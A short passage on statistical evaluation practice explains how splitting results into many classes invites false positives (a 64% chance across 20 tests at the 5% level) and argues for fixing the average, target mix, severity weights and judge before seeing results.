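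Splitting results finely also gives people more chances to find the result they want. If a change has no effect and an evaluator tests 20 independent classes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant effect. A company can then advertise an improvement in that class, or a critic can accuse it of harm. Fixing an average in advance prevents this, provided that the evaluator also fixes the target mix, the severity weights and the judge before seeing the results, since any of these could otherwise be chosen to produce a favourable answer.
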